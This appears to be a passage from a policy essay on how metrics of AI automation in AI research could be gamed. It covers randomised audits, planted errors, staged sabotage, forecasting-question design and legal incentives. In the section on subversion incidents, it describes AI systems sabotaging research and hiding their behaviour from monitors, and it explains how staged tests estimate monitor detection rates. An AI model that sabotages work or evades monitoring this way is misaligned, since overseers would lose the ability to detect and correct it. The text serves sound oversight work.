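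Randomisation allows more openness. A regulator could publish nine oversight measures in January, draw three by lottery in December and base the year's assessment on those. Each measure has a one-in-three chance of selection and a one-third weight if selected, so on average it counts for one-ninth, just as it would if the regulator used all nine. But the regulator has to audit only three, and companies can't safely neglect any of the nine. The drawback is that a company might improve six measures and get no credit because the lottery picked the other three. Bevan and Hood think regulators can defend this kind of uncertainty if they publish the procedure beforehand and the details afterwards. They compare it to speed cameras, where drivers may know a camera's location but not whether it is switched on.

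Using several measures at once, which Manheim calls diversification, reduces the temptation to neglect what isn't measured. If a school's rating depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, science and art count for nothing, so even a crude measure of them could help. But each new measure brings its own loopholes, and a long list makes it harder for people to know what to aim for. Adding measures also doesn't help if one trick works on all of them. Testing pupils in more subjects won't stop them from cheating, and if a company's own software produces all nine oversight figures, changing one setting could improve them all.

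A regulator can also wait until the end of the year to decide how it will judge companies. If it finds that teams moved their agents to a tool with weaker review, it can give that tool more weight. Companies can't game a rule that doesn't exist yet, but those acting in good faith can't plan for it either, and they learn too late what they should have done differently. Officials could also choose weights that favour a company they like. Manheim suggests leaving only part of the metric open, such as the weights, and giving the decision to someone who isn't directly involved. Another option is to set the rules of a lottery in advance and draw the weights at the end of the year.

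### Publish the method, hide the sample

Hiding a metric doesn't remove its flaws, and it keeps well-meaning outsiders from finding and fixing them. Computer security specialists have long dealt with this problem. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained its design. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a design can slow an attacker, but argue that relying on it creates false confidence.

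Publishing an AI indicator lets outsiders find its flaws. Bodkin and colleagues could point out that AI can "lead" a task on Epoch AI's scale even if the person who approves the result doesn't understand it, because Epoch AI had published the scale. But publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will find and fix the flaws. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that open software is safer only if people study it and developers fix the bugs quickly.

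The analogy with software security is limited because indicators can be harder to fix. A developer can often fix a security flaw without changing what the program does, but a regulator who closes a loophole in an indicator may make the new figures impossible to compare with the old ones. Some flaws can't be fixed at all. A count of approvals, for example, will always reward clicking "approve", however carefully it is defined.

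Security researchers often report a flaw privately and publish it after the developer has had time to respond. A regulator could treat loopholes in an indicator the same way, for example by asking researchers to wait 90 days while it amends the definition. Companies would have less time to exploit a known loophole, and the public would still learn about it.

Regulators need to keep secret only what has to be unpredictable, such as which projects they will audit and which errors they have planted. They can publish the definitions and formulas from the start, and the sample once the assessment is over. A regulator could also publish a hash of the sample in advance, so that anyone could later check that it hadn't changed the sample to suit the results.

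### Five metrics under pressure

Manheim also recommends "pre-gaming", which means imagining how people would exploit a metric before adopting it. The table applies this method to five of the metrics Chan and colleagues propose. Nobody has tested these metrics with penalties attached, so the entries are inferences from the weaknesses Chan and colleagues identify and the kinds of gaming seen elsewhere.

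| Metric | Likeliest gaming | Direction of pressure | Cross-check | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Count few decisions as high-stakes; describe AI's recommendations as background analysis | Down | Compare AI drafts with final decisions, for a random sample | Influence that leaves no record |
| Researcher time | Leave review windows open; label other work as review | Up, for time spent on review | Planted errors | How hard people are thinking |
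| Distribution of compute | Label agents' work as ordinary experiments | Down for regulators, up for investors | Outside classification of random jobs; total electricity use | Efficiency gains that let agents do more with less |
| Capital share of spending | Move costs between research and products | Either way, and probably weak | Audited accounts and tax records | Changes in chip prices; large training runs |
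| AI subversion incidents | Classify sabotage as a mistake; monitor less | Down | Staged sabotage; outside reading of random logs | Sabotage that no monitor recognises |

For high-stakes decisions, Chan and colleagues suggest a survey in which staff tick what AI did. The options include drafting the decision memo and making a recommendation that people adopted "without significant modification". A manager could rewrite two paragraphs of an AI system's plan and leave the recommendation box blank. An auditor could catch this by comparing the first draft with the final decision. But if a researcher talks through an idea with an AI system and later proposes it as their own, there may be no draft to compare.

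Software that classifies what is on researchers' screens would measure how they spend their time. Chan and colleagues want companies to report both the mean and the median, which can differ a lot. If 20 out of 100 researchers spend half their time checking AI's work and the other 80 spend none, the mean is 10% and the median is zero, so a company that could choose between them would publish the mean.

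A minimum review time might not help. Manheim cites the safety specialist Steven Shorrock's observation that a limit on a measure of efficiency turns into a target. When regulators capped the hours flight crews could work, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. Similarly, a five-minute minimum for reviewing AI-written code could become the usual time for changes that need an hour.

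The reported distribution of compute depends on what a company counts as an agent's work. Suppose that agents use 5% of a company's research compute to reason and write code, and the experiments they launch use another 40%. The company could report autonomous work as 5% or 45% of the total and have good records to support either figure. The 5% fits Chan and colleagues' category of internal inference, which means running finished models inside the company. A regulator interested in autonomy would probably want the 45%, and would need a rule that assigns each experiment to the person or agent that started it.

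Capital share is relatively hard to falsify, because companies already track research spending for their budgets and taxes. But it can change for reasons unrelated to automation. If a company spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff and other research costs, its capital share is 80%. If the price of computing halves and nothing else changes, the share falls to 67%, even though AI does as much of the work as before.

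A count of subversion incidents means little unless the regulator also knows how many the company would have noticed. Staged sabotage can provide an estimate:

estimated incidents = incidents found / share of staged sabotage detected

A company that finds 12 real incidents with monitors that catch 60% of staged attempts has probably had about 20. If it cuts its monitoring so that it catches only 30% of staged attempts and finds six incidents, the estimate is still 20, so weaker monitoring doesn't improve the company's result. Both estimates are probably too low, because an AI system that hides its behaviour on its own initiative may be harder to catch than one that researchers have told to misbehave.

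Comparing the metrics could also expose gaming. If computing power for agents and capital share both rose sharply while staff reported no change in AI's role in decisions, an auditor would have good reason to look at those decisions first. But the company collects all five metrics, so their agreement is reassuring only if an outsider has checked some of the records.

### A question that can resolve the wrong way

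Forecasters can't demand a company's records, but they can choose how a question is worded. A forecasting question "resolves" when someone rules on the answer using a source named in advance. An example is "Will Anthropic report that Claude leads at least half of its AI R&D by the end of 2027?" The reported share was 26% in August 2026 and rising fast, so the question seems like a simple way to forecast how far delegation will go.

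A forecasting question about how much research a company delegates to Claude could resolve yes without much change in delegation. A newer Claude model might rate a task 4 where an older one rated it 3. The company could drop tasks that Claude does badly, or shift its research towards those it does well. An executive might also say in an interview that Claude now leads most of the company's research, and someone would have to decide whether that counts as a report.

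The question could also resolve no even if delegation has passed one half, because Anthropic might stop publishing the figure, adopt a new scale, or release the December 2027 figure in January 2028. Epoch AI's scale also makes the question ambiguous, because "autonomous" is a separate level above "leads". If 40% of the work is at the "leads" level and 30% is autonomous, the answer is 70% if the question means "leads or higher" and 40% if it means "leads" alone. On the narrower reading, further automation could lower the figure by moving work from "leads" to "autonomous".

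These possibilities can make a forecast misleading even if the forecaster is right about delegation. Take someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that Claude will really lead half the work. If it does, they expect a qualifying report 70% of the time. If it doesn't, they expect one 20% of the time, because of generous ratings or loose wording. Their probability of a yes is then

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60%

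A reader who takes this as a forecast of delegation will greatly underestimate the forecaster's confidence. They would also learn little from a "no", because on these numbers there would still be a 60% chance (0.24 / 0.40) that Claude was leading half the work.

### A better version of the question

A more careful version might ask: "For any month from January to December 2027, will at least 50% of Anthropic's AI R&D score 4 or 5 on Epoch AI's scale, as published in June 2026?" The question should come with rules such as these:

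- The answer comes from Anthropic's first published figure for each month, using the same tasks, weights and rating method as for August 2026. Figures count if they appear by March 31, 2028. Remarks in interviews do not count.
- If Anthropic changes its method but scores at least one month both ways, the person resolving the question adjusts later figures by the difference.
- If Anthropic publishes no comparable figure, the answer comes from an outside evaluator who has seen the company's records and used the same scale.
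- If neither source exists by the deadline, the question resolves as "no comparable figure", not as "no".

Under the second rule, if Anthropic rated June's work at 42% with the old method and 51% with the new one, a December figure of 56% from the new method would count as 47% and would not resolve the question yes. The adjustment is rough because the two methods might not stay nine points apart as the share grows, but it is better than counting the effect of a new rater as an increase in delegation.

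A fallback source is useful only if it measures the same thing as the original source. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's research had sped up, for example, can't be converted into a share of work led by AI. The question writer should therefore treat the outside evaluator as a possible fallback and keep the last rule.

That rule also has a drawback. A company is more likely to stop publishing a number when it expects an awkward result, so the months with published figures may not be typical. Forecasters should forecast separately whether the series will continue. If they think an embarrassing figure would probably go unpublished, they should say so in that forecast rather than hide it in the main one.

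Asking the same question about an audited figure also helps. If the reported share reaches 50% and an auditor's estimate for the same month is 35%, the forecaster learns that the company overstated the share, much as the patient surveys showed that English emergency departments' reports were too favorable. Another question could be whether the two figures will differ by more than ten points. Perhaps few companies will allow such audits at first, and those that do may have the most accurate figures, so a small gap at one company wouldn't prove much about the rest.

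Large bets on the answer would also create pressure to manipulate the figure, as bets apparently did at a Paris weather station. A market on this question should bar Anthropic's staff from trading, because they could know the figure before it is published and some might be able to influence it.

### Forecasting a number before and after it becomes law

A forecast based on voluntary figures may fail once a law depends on them. Numbers often gain consequences their designers didn't plan. Manheim describes a British reading test that was created to find young children who needed help but that officials then used to judge schools and teachers.

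Forecasters can prepare for this by making separate forecasts for each case. They first need to define legal force, for example as a binding rule, in effect by June 30, 2027, under which the share of AI-led work triggers a duty, penalty or restriction for Anthropic. A law that only required the company to report the share would not count. They can then estimate the chance that the reported and audited shares reach 50% in each case, assuming that both figures exist. These numbers are invented:

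| | Reported share reaches 50% | Audited share reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The number has no legal force | 70% | 65% |
| The number has legal force | 40% | 60% |

This forecaster expects legal force to come with a large fall in the reported share but only a small fall in the audited share, which suggests gaming. If both had fallen to 40%, the forecaster would be predicting that Anthropic would actually delegate less.

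The difference between the rows isn't the effect of the law, however, because legislators are more likely to act if AI is taking over research quickly. Delegation may therefore have already been higher in the world where they pass a law, which would raise both figures in the bottom row and could hide a reduction caused by the law. Comparing the reported and audited figures within a row avoids most of this problem, because both describe the same company under the same rules.
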